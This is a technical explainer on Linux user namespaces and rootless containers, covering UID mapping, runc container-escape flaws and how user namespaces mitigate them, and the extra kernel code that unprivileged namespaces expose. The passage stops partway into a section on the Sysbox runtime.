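# Unprivileged user namespaces and rootless containers: what they protect and what they expose

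## What are user namespaces and rootless containers?

A user namespace is a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own user IDs and its own set of root powers. Root is the administrator account, which can normally do anything on the machine. A process can be root inside its user namespace while the rest of the machine, the host, treats it as an ordinary user's process. Rootless containers use this feature to let someone with no administrative rights create and run containers, and the root account inside them has no special power over the host. Several coding agents also use user namespaces, through a small program called bubblewrap, to confine the commands they run.

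A user who becomes root in a private user namespace can use parts of the kernel that only real root could reach before, and attackers have used flaws in those parts to take over whole machines. Linux distributions differ on who should be allowed to create user namespaces.

### Root, capabilities and the shared kernel

The kernel is the core program of the operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and the network, and every process on the machine shares it. To open a file or send a packet, a process makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses. The decision depends largely on the process's user ID (UID), which is a number. Names such as "alice" are there for people and programs, and the kernel uses only the numbers. Groups of users also have numeric IDs (GIDs).

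Traditional Unix let processes running as root (UID 0) skip all permission checks and applied the checks in full to every other process. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists. CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network interfaces, firewalls and routing tables. CAP_SETUID lets a process change its UID at will. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems and so many other operations that *capabilities(7)* says it could plausibly be called "the new root".

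Ordinary users sometimes need to do something that requires root privileges, such as changing their own password. Unix handles this with setuid root programs, which run with root privileges no matter who starts them. These programs are a constant security risk because the user who starts one may be hostile and controls much of the environment in which it runs.

A namespace gives the processes in it their own view of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. The manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including mount namespaces (which file systems appear where), network namespaces, PID namespaces (process numbers) and user namespaces. A container is a group of processes with its own view of such resources, especially the file tree, so it can use a different Linux distribution from the host's. A program called the container runtime sets it up. All the containers on a machine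 share the host's kernel and make their system calls to it, so one exploitable flaw in that kernel can undo the isolation of every container.

### How ordinary users got access

Creating most types of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and setuid root programs are a large part of the reason. Without this requirement, an ordinary user could create a private mount namespace, put a forged password file in place of the real one, and run a setuid root program that relies on that file. The program would then act on the forgery with real root powers. Inside a user namespace this trick gains nothing, because a setuid program there can become at most the namespace's own root. If the program owner's user ID isn't mapped into the namespace, the kernel silently ignores the setuid bit and runs the program with the user's existing powers, according to the manual page *user_namespaces(7)*.

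Until 2013 the kernel required three capabilities of anyone creating a user namespace. Eric Biederman (2012), the feature's main developer, deleted that check in *userns*, a patch of 19 November. The eight deleted lines included a comment saying that the check would hopefully go away once support was complete. Biederman argued that the developers had by then gone through every permission check in the kernel, and that even a full set of capabilities was safe because it counted only within the namespace. On 11 December, in *user namespace and namespace infrastructure changes for 3.8*, Biederman (2012) asked Linus Torvalds to merge the work. He called it small but very significant for containers, and complained that the "tyrrany" (his spelling) of protecting setuid root programs kept new kernel features from ordinary users. Linux 3.8 came out on 18 February 2013 (KernelNewbies, *Linux 3.8*),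 and from then on any user could create a user namespace. Biederman's argument concerned whether the permission checks were correct and did not address bugs in the code behind them.

### What happens when a process creates one

*Namespaces in operation, part 5* (Kerrisk, 2013) shows how to create a user namespace from an ordinary account with UID 1000. A small test program uses the `clone` system call with the flag `CLONE_NEWUSER` to start a child process in a new user namespace. The child prints its credentials every few seconds, which at first are UID 65534, GID 65534 and a complete set of capabilities.

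A new user namespace has no mapping between inside and outside IDs, so the kernel shows a placeholder (65534 by default) for any ID it cannot translate. The first process has capabilities so that it can set up the namespace before others join. The kernel also provides a file named `uid_map` for each process. From a second terminal, Kerrisk wrote the line `0 1000 1` to the child's file. The child then reported its UID as 0 without having restarted, while the rest of the machine still saw it as UID 1000.

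Container runtimes write the map before starting the container's program. They do this because the kernel normally clears a process's capabilities when a process with a nonzero UID starts a new program. Kerrisk demonstrated this by launching a shell in a new namespace before writing the map. The shell had no capabilities left and could not write the map for itself.

The new capabilities apply only inside the namespace. The process has none in the parent namespace, even if real root created the new one. If the process then creates a network namespace, its user namespace owns that network namespace, and CAP_NET_ADMIN lets the process configure only the interfaces there. Some operations affect the whole machine and are not isolated by any namespace, such as setting the calendar clock, loading a kernel module or creating a device. They require capabilities in the initial user namespace, which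 exists from boot. The user who created the new namespace holds every capability over it from the parent, and over any namespaces nested below it.

### How the kernel translates user IDs

Each line of `uid_map` holds three numbers: the start of a range of IDs inside the namespace, the start of the matching range outside, and the length of both. For any inside ID within the range, the rule is:

host ID = outside start + inside ID − inside start

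Take a developer with UID 1000, to whom the administrator has also assigned 65,536 spare IDs beginning at 100000. These are subordinate IDs, and no account on the host uses them. With these numbers Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces* arrives at a map of two lines:

| Inside start | Outside start | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100000 | 65536 |

Container root has inside ID 0, which falls under the upper line, so it maps to 1000 + 0 − 0 = 1000, the developer's own UID on the host. UID 33, which Debian-based images give to the web server's account, falls under the lower line and maps to 100000 + 33 − 1 = 100032. The 1 is subtracted because the lower line's range starts at inside ID 1. The last available inside ID, 65536, maps to 165535.

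The kernel uses the host ID to decide who may access a file. If container root creates a file in a shared directory, the developer owns it. If the web server creates one, it belongs to 100032, which has no username on the host. The host's real root has no ID inside the container, so a directory listing there shows root's files as belonging to 65534. Container root cannot override the permissions on those files, because the capability to bypass file permissions applies only when the file's user and group are both mapped.

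### The helper that writes the map

An ordinary user may write only a one-line map, which translates that user's own ID to an ID inside the namespace. This is enough for a program that only checks whether it is running as root, but installing software is harder. In *Minimizing Privilege for Building HPC Containers*, Priedhorsky, Randles and colleagues (2021) tried to install the OpenSSH client in a container with a single mapped ID. On CentOS, the installation failed when the package manager tried to change a file's owner. On Debian, the package manager failed earlier, when it tried to drop its root privileges and switch to UID 100, which was not in the map.

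A map with a whole range of IDs needs CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace, which an ordinary user does not have. Runtimes usually rely on two helper programs instead, `newuidmap` for user IDs and `newgidmap` for group IDs. These are installed either as setuid root or with the single capability they need. The runtime creates the user namespace, then calls `newuidmap` with the process ID of a process in it and the three numbers for each range. According to Arch Linux's *NEWUIDMAP(1)* (2026), the helper checks that the caller owns the process and checks the requested outside IDs against `/etc/subuid`, the file where the administrator assigns ranges to users (the developer's entry would end in `100000:65536`), before it writes the map. It can write the map only once per process because the kernel accepts a single write.

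This leaves a small privileged part in an otherwise unprivileged design. Priedhorsky, Randles and colleagues treat the helper as a security boundary and know of real errors in such checks. The administrator can also assign the wrong UID range. In their example, Alice's range mistakenly includes host UID 1001, which belongs to Bob and appears as UID 65537 in her container. As container root, she can switch to UID 65537, and the kernel then gives her access to all of Bob's files.

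Leaving a group can give a process more access. Unix checks a file's permissions for its owner, then for its group, then for everyone else, and stops at the first category that fits. An administrator can therefore let everyone except the group "managers" run a reboot command. A manager who could leave the group would fall into "everyone else" and be able to reboot the machine. Before user namespaces, only privileged processes could drop groups, so this was not a problem. Linux 3.19 added a way to disable `setgroups`, the system call used to drop groups, within a user namespace, and an unprivileged process must now do this before it can write a group map. `newgidmap` has to take the same precaution for its callers, and an earlier version failed to.

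### Types of container

Priedhorsky, Randles and colleagues wanted to let scientists build containers directly on supercomputers, where users almost never get root. They sorted containers by whether they use a user namespace and whether setting it up requires privilege on the host.

| | User namespace | IDs available inside | Who container root is on the host | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
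| Type I | None | The host's own | Root | Docker |
| Type II | Set up with privilege | Many | Typically an ordinary user | Rootless Podman |
| Type III | Set up without privilege | One user, one group | The user who started it | Charliecloud |

Docker is in the top row because of its default mode, but it added a Type II mode in 2019. Rootless Podman, Red Hat's alternative to Docker, runs as an ordinary user but is Type II because it calls a privileged helper, `newuidmap`. Charliecloud, a container system for scientific computing, doesn't use the helper. It gets around the software installation problem with `fakeroot`, a wrapper that intercepts requests such as a change of file owner and reports success without making the change, so every file still belongs to the one user. This does no harm for most scientific applications, but a service that depends on several separate accounts would need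 the wider map.

The classification does not cover which user runs the container runtime. Rootless Containers, a community project that documents the technique, counts a container as rootless only if both the runtime and the contents run without root. The project accepts small helpers such as `newuidmap` as exceptions. It rejects Docker's "userns-remap" mode, in which a background service running as root places each container in a user namespace. That mode and rootless Podman are both Type II under the 2021 criteria, even though an attacker who takes over the runtime gets root on the host with Docker's remapping and only a user's account with rootless Podman.

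### Who needs permission to create a user namespace

"The container uses a user namespace" can describe three different arrangements. The differences matter to an administrator considering whether to stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces, because that ban breaks only some of the arrangements.

In one arrangement, a runtime with root powers puts the container in a user namespace. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, does this for a pod (its unit of one or more containers) when the pod's configuration contains `hostUsers: false`. Kubernetes declared the option ready for general use in version 1.36, in April 2026. By default, a process running as root in a container is also root on the host. The option instead gives each pod host IDs that no other pod shares. File ownership was long an obstacle because the software had to change the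 owner of every file in an attached volume before a pod could start. A newer kernel feature, ID-mapped mounts, translates the owners when the volume is mounted, without changing the ownership stored on disk.

Because root creates the namespace here, the host can stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces and the pods will still start. However, the kernel setting `max_user_namespaces` caps how many user namespaces each user, including root (UID 0), may create. Setting it to zero to block ordinary users also stops Kubernetes from giving pods their own user namespaces.

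With a rootless container, an ordinary user of the host starts the runtime, which creates the user namespace under that user's ID. The host must therefore allow unprivileged users to create user namespaces, or at least allow that user or program to do so. `newuidmap` can't get around a ban, because it only writes a UID map for a namespace that already exists.

The remaining arrangement is nesting, where code already inside a container or sandbox creates another user namespace. Its uses, according to the Kubernetes project, include running Docker inside Docker and building containers without privilege. A coding agent that runs in a container and wraps each command in bubblewrap also nests namespaces. The kernel allows up to 32 levels. Both the outer runtime's system call filter, if it has one, and the host's own settings must allow the request, because the container shares the host's kernel.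 The kernel also counts a nested namespace against the limits of its creators at every level above, so nesting cannot be used to escape a cap.

Who started the outer container makes little difference to whether a nested one can be created. Root inside a pod with its own user namespace is an ordinary user ID on the host, so its request to create another user namespace counts as unprivileged. A company whose Kubernetes machines have no ordinary users may therefore still need to allow unprivileged creation of user namespaces on them if its pods run nested containers.

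## What does a rootless container save when an escape succeeds?

When a process escapes from a container, the kernel still checks its actions against its user ID on the host. Without a user namespace, container root has the same ID as the host's root, so an attacker who escapes as root usually controls the machine. With one, the escaped process runs as an ordinary user on the host. In some attacks, the escape then fails at its last step. In others, the attacker gets out but can reach only what that user can reach.

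The most detailed recent evidence comes from three flaws in runc, the container runtime that Docker and many Kubernetes machines use. Sarai (2025) disclosed them on behalf of runc's maintainers on 5 November, in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. Each could lead to a full escape, but the defences that work differ from one flaw to another.

### Two flaws that file permissions stop

The kernel generates the files in `/proc`, and writing to some of them changes how the whole machine behaves. For example, `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern` can name a program for the kernel to start whenever a process crashes. The kernel runs that program outside every namespace and with full root powers, so anyone who can write to the file can take over the host. `/proc/sysrq-trigger` accepts emergency commands that can crash the machine.

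runc keeps containers away from such files in two ways. It mounts some of them read-only, and it masks others by mounting the container's `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty, on top of them. CVE-2025-31133 (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded flaw) arose because runc did not check properly that this file really was `/dev/null`. An attacker who had put a link in its place could make runc mount a sensitive `/proc` file inside the container, open for writing. In a milder variant the file was missing, and runc silently skipped the masking. This exposed information about the host but did not allow an escape. CVE-2025-52565 was a similar mistake in the code that sets up the container's console.

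Both flaws removed runc's own barrier, so an attacker could bring `core_pattern` into the container, but they left the file's ordinary permissions in place. Host root owns the file, and only host root may write to it. If the user namespace doesn't map host root, container root has some other host ID, such as the developer's 1000. That ID doesn't own the file, so the kernel refuses the write. Container root can't override the permissions either, because the file's owner isn't mapped.

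Sarai therefore lists user namespaces as a mitigation for both flaws, provided that host root is not mapped into the namespace. Running the container's program as a non-root user also works, as long as the program cannot become root through a setuid program. But many images are built to run as root, and a user namespace gives the same protection without changing the image.

AppArmor and SELinux were less dependable. Both are kernel security modules, which can restrict even a program that runs as root. The default AppArmor profile in Docker and Podman would have blocked the writes in CVE-2025-31133, but not those in CVE-2025-52565, because containers need access to their console. SELinux would have blocked the second but not the first, because runc gave the mount over a masked file a label that the container was allowed to use, while the console mount kept its original label. Without the third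 flaw, each module could therefore have stopped one of these two.

### A flaw that used the runtime's own powers

When runc starts a container, it writes the name of the container's AppArmor profile or SELinux label to a file in `/proc`. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect that write to a different `/proc` file. In the simple version, the write went to a file where it had no effect, so the container started without its intended restrictions. The attacker could then use either of the other two flaws without those restrictions.

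The full version of the attack redirected the write to a file where it could do harm. According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, even the name of Docker's default AppArmor profile would crash the host if it were written to `/proc/sysrq-trigger`. runc also writes kernel settings, which a container's configuration can supply as free text. An attacker who redirected one of those writes to `core_pattern` could escape the container completely.

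AppArmor and SELinux do not stop this version because most policies let the runtime write to these files so that it can set up containers. Container root's user ID on the host matters less here too, since runc does the writing, and runc runs as root on most installations.

Under a rootless runtime, runc lacks that power because it runs as the developer, who cannot write to `core_pattern` or `sysrq-trigger`. OSV describes the privilege escalation as "entirely mitigated" in this case. The simple version of the attack could presumably still leave a rootless container without its AppArmor profile, because a write that has no effect needs no special permission, but the file permissions on `/proc` would still apply.

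| Defence | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User namespace without host root | Stops the escape | Stops the escape | Not on the maintainers' list |
| Rootless container | Stops the escape | Stops the escape | Stops the escalation to root |
| Default AppArmor profile | Works only if the attacker lacks CVE-2025-52881 | Does not help | Does not stop the full version |
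| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Works only if the attacker lacks CVE-2025-52881 | Does not stop the full version |

The difference between the first two rows matters for Kubernetes. Its design document for the feature, *KEP-127* (2021), explicitly excludes running the container runtime without root from its goals, so root on the host still starts a pod with `hostUsers: false`. The maintainers' advice supports that arrangement against the first two flaws but gives no such assurance for the third.

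All three attacks require some control over how containers start, for example through a malicious image or a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions Docker follows to build an image. Breaking into a web server inside a running container does not by itself give an attacker this control. A service that builds or runs containers for strangers is much more exposed.

Administrators can close the three flaws by updating to runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or a later release, but it can be hard to tell which releases are exposed to a flaw. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) tested releases of runc and two other runtimes, crun and youki, for race flaws, in which an attacker changes a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. An advisory or tracker listed every exposed release in only 11 of 21 cases. A user namespace works even against a flaw that nobody has recorded, provided the attack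 eventually needs host root's permissions.

### LXC's policy

Sarai warned the maintainers of other runtimes before publishing. The developers of crun and youki found similar flaws and prepared fixes. LXC, an older container system, appeared to have some similar bugs, but its developers do not treat such escapes as security issues if the container has no user namespace.

In its security policy, LXC calls a container "privileged" if root inside it is also root on the host. The developers say such containers "aren't and cannot be root-safe". They know of several ways to escape, some of which can't be blocked without disabling so much that an average container would stop working. New escapes from privileged containers therefore don't usually get a CVE number or an urgent fix. The project has held this view since at least 2015, according to *Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container*.

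In LXC's unprivileged containers, the user namespace is the main barrier, and AppArmor, SELinux and seccomp are an extra layer. Privileged containers rely mainly on those three mechanisms, which LXC's developers trust only to prevent accidental damage. LXC's published flaws can't fairly be compared with runc's, because runc's maintainers issue CVEs for escapes that LXC's developers would regard as expected.

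### Escapes before 2025

An earlier runc flaw, CVE-2024-21626, allowed attackers to escape a container. runc accidentally left a host directory open while starting a container, and a malicious image could use it as its working directory. This gave the container's processes access to the host's whole file system with the privileges of the container software, which is generally root (Brockmeier, 2024, *Another runc container breakout*). With those privileges, an attacker could then run commands as root on the host.

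Kubernetes (2024) demonstrated the same exploit with and without a user namespace. The developers said the namespace greatly reduced the impact but did not completely prevent the flaw from being exploited. An escaped process could still do whatever a file's permissions allow users outside its owner and group to do. On a typical Linux machine, for instance, it could read the list of accounts in `/etc/passwd` but not the password hashes in `/etc/shadow`.

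In 2023, the Kubernetes developers demonstrated an exploit of CVE-2022-0492, a missing permission check in control groups, the kernel feature that limits a container's use of memory and processor time. Without a user namespace, the flaw let a container with no special privileges read and write any host file and start processes as host root. The exploit did not work in a pod with its own user namespace.

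A developer of the Kubernetes feature made both demonstrations, and each covers a single exploit. They show how the protection works but provide little evidence of how often it would help.

Reeves, Tian and colleagues ran a broader test in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, presented at a security conference in 2021. They collected 59 CVEs published between January 2016 and March 2021 for 11 container runtimes. A CVE entry rarely explains how an attack works, so they searched the US government's vulnerability database, GitHub and Google for public exploits and found them for 28 of the CVEs. They broke each exploit down into the attacker's steps and sorted the flaws by cause and impact. Thirteen of the 28 CVEs allowed an escape. Nine exploits covered all 13, because two exploits combined three flaws each.

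In all nine exploits, the container could reach something that belonged to the host. One exploit, for CVE-2019-5736, overwrote the host's runc program so that the attacker's code would run the next time someone started a container. Another used a control socket that containerd, a program that manages containers, had left open to the containers. When the researchers applied user namespaces to each affected runtime and tried the exploits again, seven failed. For example, the kernel blocked container root from opening the runc program or connecting to the socket because host root owned both.

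Both surviving exploits used a program that ran as root on the host while relying on files the attacker controlled. In CVE-2018-15664 the program was a Docker helper, and in CVE-2019-19921 it was runc, which an attacker could trick while it was mounting volumes. The study did not test rootless runtimes, but with one, neither program would have run as root on the host, so both attacks would probably have been weaker.

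CVE-2019-19921 is also connected to the third flaw from 2025, because its fix was incomplete. The original attack made runc write its security label to a fake file. The fix made runc check that it was writing to a genuine `/proc` file, but not that it was the right one. Sarai and the other maintainers knew about the gap and had publicly discussed it as future work, but someone reported the flaw before they finished a more thorough fix.

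The study may underrate user namespaces in this case. The exploit ended with a write to `core_pattern`, and by Sarai's later reasoning, the kernel should refuse that write if container root is an ordinary user on the host. Nine exploits are also a small sample, and Reeves and colleagues could test only flaws with public exploits. They assumed that the administrator had dealt with kernel flaws and misconfigured containers. The seven-of-nine result is therefore good evidence that user namespaces help against flaws in container runtimes, but not a success rate for escapes in general.

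### What an escaped process can reach

The protection depends heavily on the escaped process's host ID. The table uses the developer from the earlier example, whose UID is 1000 and whose subordinate IDs start at 100000.

| Escaped process | Host ID | Host files within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root in a container without a user namespace | 0, host root | Potentially all of them |
| Root in a rootless container | 1000, the developer | The developer's own files, and files open to everyone |
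| Web server (UID 33) in that rootless container | 100032, no account | Files open to everyone, and any of the developer's container files with the same owner |
| Root in a Kubernetes pod with `hostUsers: false` | 65536 or higher, no account | Files open to everyone, and the pod's own files |

The second row is a common arrangement on a developer's machine. An attacker who escapes the container does not get root on the host, but does get the developer's account. That can expose source code, SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser data, and it lets the attacker interfere with the developer's other processes. On a laptop with one user, this data may be worth more than the operating system. If the developer sometimes uses `sudo` to run commands as root, the attacker may also be able to capture the password when it is next typed.

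A runc flaw from June 2026 shows the difference between the second and fourth rows. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes how a malicious image could make runc delete files with one particular name, or create a fixed set of links, in directories on the host. A user namespace limited this to directories where container root's host ID could write. If no account has that ID, these are in practice only the directories that everyone can write to, but if it belongs to a real user, that user's directories are exposed too. Sarai's example is a rootless container that doesn't use subordinate IDs, but the usual map with subordinate IDs has the same weakness because it also maps container root to the developer's own host ID.

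Running the program inside the container as a non-root user helps, as the third row shows, because a subordinate ID owns nothing on the host except container files. But an attacker who becomes root inside the container before escaping has the developer's access to the host. Running containers from a separate host account that owns nothing else would avoid this problem.

### How separate ID ranges protect other containers

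An escaped process can also attack neighbouring containers. Without user namespaces, the kernel treats processes in different containers as the same user if they have the same user ID (UID). Containers often share UIDs because most containerised applications run as root, and 65534 is a common choice for the rest. An attacker who escapes from one container as UID 65534 therefore owns every file that belongs to that UID in the others.

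Kubernetes avoids this by giving each pod its own range of 65,536 host IDs and reserving 0 to 65535 for the host. Suppose one pod's range starts at 65536 and another's starts at 131072. A process with UID 65534 has the host ID 65536 + 65534 = 131070 in the first pod and 131072 + 65534 = 196606 in the second. If the first process escapes, it neither owns the second pod's files nor belongs to their groups, so it can do only what their permissions allow everyone else to do. It can't send signals to the second pod's processes either. A machine has enough IDs for about 65,000 such ranges, far more than the 110 pods that Kubernetes allows on it by default.

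Containers in the same pod share its ID range, so the range doesn't protect them from each other. An escaped process can also still access files that are open to everyone. The separation is still valuable because of what an attacker could do with host root. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns that an escape could give access to the kubelet, the program that manages the pods on a machine, and through it to every other pod on that machine and possibly the whole cluster. The kubelet's files normally belong to host root, so an escaped process with an unused ID can't read them unless their permissions are too loose.

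Rootless containers do not automatically have separate user ID ranges. If one developer starts two containers with the same map, both container roots are UID 1000 on the host, and an escape from one exposes the other. LXC recommends entirely separate maps for containers that don't trust each other, ideally with 65,536 IDs each. Its developers also point out that the kernel counts some resource limits per host user ID, so a container with an overlapping map can use up the limit it shares with another container without escaping.

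### Kubernetes pods have to ask for it

User namespaces became generally available in Kubernetes in April 2026, but a pod still shares the host's user IDs unless it sets `hostUsers: false`. The title of the earlier version 1.33 announcement, "User Namespaces enabled by default!", is easy to misread. From that version on, administrators no longer had to turn on a feature flag, but each pod still had to opt in.

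Before version 1.30, Kubernetes could start a pod without the user namespace it was configured to use, and report no error, if the container runtime did not support the feature. According to Kubernetes, version 1.33 was the first in which the central server could rely on such a pod either getting its namespace or failing to start.

Some pods, such as those that load kernel modules, cannot use the feature. Every file system that a pod uses as a volume must support ID-mapped mounts, and NFS, a widely used network file system, did not when Kubernetes 1.33 came out. The machine normally needs Linux 6.3 or later and either CRI-O or containerd 2.0, which Kubernetes uses to manage containers.

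Opting in to user namespaces can also loosen other controls. Kubernetes's standard security policies restrict which pods may run as root or have extra capabilities. Administrators can relax these rules for pods with `hostUsers: false`, on the grounds that root and capabilities apply only inside the pod. This makes it easier to run existing software, but it makes security depend more on the user namespace.

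### When the attacker controls the kernel

A flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the kernel bypasses all of this protection. An earlier study of kernel exploits in containers, which Reeves and colleagues summarise, found that every exploit escalated its privileges through the same kernel function, which replaces a process's credentials. The process can then become host root regardless of the user ID map. LXC therefore calls its unprivileged containers safe only for administrators who keep up with kernel security fixes. A virtual machine addresses this problem by giving the code inside it a separate kernel.

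User namespaces can make such kernel flaws easier to reach. Wiz's *Enhancing Kubernetes security with user namespaces* points out that the exploit for CVE-2022-0185 needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which a process gets automatically in a new user namespace. But a container can run in a user namespace without being allowed to create more. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), which reproduces the runc maintainers' advisory, most container runtimes apply a seccomp filter that blocks a container from creating new user namespaces, whether or not it already has its own.

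## Why does a user namespace let ordinary users reach more kernel code?

An ordinary user can become root in a private user namespace with one command. Cloudflare gives the example of a user named fred, with UID 1000, who types `unshare -rU` and gets a shell running as UID 0. If fred adds `-n`, the command also creates a network namespace, where he can add network interfaces and write firewall rules that the kernel would have refused before. These interfaces and rules affect only fred's namespace, but the code that creates them runs in the kernel that everyone on the machine shares.

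### Host checks and namespace checks

A process can have a capability in one user namespace and lack it in another, so every capability check in the kernel has to specify a namespace. The function `ns_capable()`, in *linux/kernel/capability.c*, takes a user namespace and a capability, and tests whether the process has that capability in that namespace. The function `capable()` takes only a capability and always tests for it in the initial user namespace, which is the host's.

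Kernel developers choose which check to use for each operation. Setting the clock affects the whole machine, so it needs a host check, which fred fails. Each UTS namespace has its own hostname. When a process changes the hostname, the kernel checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the process's UTS namespace, according to *user_namespaces(7)*.

A firewall rule works in a similar way:

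1. Fred's process asks for a user namespace and a network namespace in a single system call. The kernel always creates the user namespace first, so it owns the network namespace.
2. The process now has every capability in the user namespace, including CAP_NET_ADMIN.
3. It opens a netlink socket, a channel for sending configuration messages to the kernel, and asks for a new firewall table.
4. The kernel checks for CAP_NET_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the network namespace. The process has it.
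5. The kernel's packet-filter code, nf_tables, reads the message and builds the table in kernel memory.

Much of the network code originally used host checks, so fred would have failed at step 4. Biederman replaced many of them with namespace checks so that an unprivileged user who had created both namespaces could use the network. That change gave such users access to packet sockets, which send and receive raw network traffic, and to the messages that configure packet filtering and IPsec encryption.

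The same thing happened more gradually with file systems. Since Linux 3.8, a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its mount namespace has been able to mount `/proc` and `/sys`. Linux 3.9 extended this to tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, and Linux 5.11 extended it to overlayfs, which combines several directory trees into one. Mounting a file system stored on a disk or other block device still requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host.

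### What can go wrong

Developers sometimes choose the wrong permission check. Netfilter, the framework that includes nf_tables, keeps a list of helpers for tracking connections of particular protocols, such as FTP. All network namespaces shared this list, but the kernel checked for CAP_NET_ADMIN only in the namespace that owned the caller's netlink socket. Cernekee showed that an ordinary user who got "Operation not permitted" on the host could read the list from a new namespace, and fixed the flaw by also requiring CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host.

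More often, the check is correct but the code that runs after it has a bug. Fred is allowed to add a firewall table to a private network namespace. But if nf_tables writes past the end of a buffer while reading fred's message, it can overwrite other kernel memory, which holds data for every process on the machine. The network namespace keeps fred's rules separate from everyone else's, but the kernel stores them all in the same memory.

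Biederman's 2012 argument for opening user namespaces to everyone was about the checks. Three years later, in a discussion of a patch to restrict user namespaces, the developer Andy Lutomirski pointed out that the attack surface also included the code for configuring firewalls. Biederman (2015), replying in *[PATCH] userns/capability*, agreed that this code should count and admitted to having "totally forgotten" the network stack in a rough estimate. Biederman did not know how the firewall code compared with the about 130,000 lines of network code that unprivileged users could already reach.

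### How a request can load more code

Much of the kernel's code is in modules, which are files on disk that the kernel can load into memory. A process needs CAP_SYS_MODULE on the host to load one directly, but the kernel also loads modules automatically. For example, if a process tries to create a type of socket whose code isn't in memory, the kernel runs a program called `modprobe` with root powers to load the right module.

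A contributor to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, showed that an ordinary user can cause the kernel to call `modprobe`. The contributor replaced `modprobe` with a script that logged each call. An ordinary user then ran an exploit that opened a socket to the kernel's cryptography code, and the kernel called `modprobe` within the same second. The exploit did not involve a user namespace, because opening such a socket requires no capability. A user namespace lets an ordinary user make requests they couldn't otherwise make, such as creating a particular type of network device.

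Biederman said in 2015 that these additional requests would not load modules, because automatic loading required the proper permissions in the initial user namespace. That isn't true of network devices on at least one recent kernel. *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary*, by the security company Edera, describes trying to create 20 types of virtual network device from inside new user and network namespaces. Nine attempts succeeded, and the other 11 failed after reaching the code for the device type. The kernel loaded more than 15 modules during these attempts.

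Developers have argued for years about whether ordinary users should be able to trigger the loading of kernel modules. Rosenberg (2010), in *[PATCH RFC] Restrictions on module loading*, proposed a restriction because many kernel flaws are in individual modules rather than the core. Torvalds (2017), in *[PATCH v5 next 0/5] Improve Module autoloading infrastructure*, suggested simply requiring capabilities. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, giraffedata (2017), in *Permission to cause kernel modules to be loaded*, argued that the code was already part of the installed kernel, which only delayed loading it for efficiency. On that view, the user gains nothing new. But a flaw in an unused module is harmless until someone can get the module loaded.

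In May 2026, Gorlas (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] module*, proposed an option to limit automatic module loading to processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. According to the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH 2/2] module*, the patch used `capable()`, which checks for privilege on the host, so root in a user namespace would fail it. A namespace check would have let fred through. The option would not help with modules already loaded or built into the kernel. Cook (2026), a longtime kernel-hardening developer, replied in June that security modules could already refuse these requests through an existing hook, and asked what problem the patch solved. Gorlas wanted to switch off automatic loading completely for everyone but root. Administrators can already set `kernel.modules_disabled`, but that stops all module loading, according to OSSO's *linux / local root exploit / module vetting*.

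### Counting the operations within reach

Edera tried to measure how much more kernel code a user namespace lets a process reach. Its developers wrote a program that attempts 40 privileged operations, such as mounting a file system or adding a firewall table. They ran it in an unprivileged container on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, with Linux 6.18. The program tried each operation directly from the container, then again from a user namespace it created there.

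In a later test with the same program, Edera counted an operation as reached unless the kernel returned one of two "permission denied" errors. Any other error counts, because the kernel must have run some of the relevant code to produce it. These are some of the published results:

| Operation | Without a user namespace | With a user namespace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a user namespace | Reached | Refused |
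| Create a network namespace | Refused | Reached |
| Mount tmpfs | Refused | Reached |
| Mount overlayfs | Refused | Reached, then failed: no such file |
| Create a network bridge | Refused | Reached |
| Add an nf_tables table | Refused | Reached, then failed: invalid argument |
| Load a BPF program (code that runs inside the kernel) | Refused | Refused |
| Create a device file | Refused | Refused |

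The container could reach 8 of the 40 operations without a user namespace and 27 with one, an increase of 237.5%. Edera advertises a 262% increase in attack surface, which counts only the 21 operations that became newly reachable (21 ÷ 8 = 262.5%). The container must also have lost access to two operations, since 8 + 21 − 2 = 27. One was creating another user namespace, as the table shows. The other is not among the 16 results that Edera printed.

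The percentage depends more on which operations Edera chose than on the two losses. Edera chose privileged operations, most of which an ordinary process can't reach by definition. If the list had also included 20 operations open to any process, the starting figure would have been 28, and the same 21 gains would have been a 75% increase. The operations also count equally, whether they lead to a few lines of well-tested code or to a large subsystem with a history of serious flaws.

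The individual results confirm that an unprivileged container can reach the packet filter from a user namespace. Edera's developers then built a working firewall there with connection-tracking rules. They also stress-tested nf_tables without crashing the kernel. They credited Amazon's patches for this, but one stress test can't show whether exploitable flaws remain.

Edera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an alternative that uses a hypervisor to give each workload its own kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?*, by a commentator with no ties to Edera, accepts the figure and extends the argument to rootless Podman and bubblewrap. The mechanism is the same, but Edera's numbers don't apply directly to these programs, because each one controls which capabilities and system calls are available to the code inside.

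### A runtime that depends on user namespaces

Edera used the same program to test Sysbox, a container runtime that puts every container in a user namespace. People use Sysbox to run Docker inside a container without making the outer container "privileged", a mode that removes most of the barriers between a container and the host. This time the program tried each operation once, with the access the runtime had given the container, without first creating a namespace of its own.

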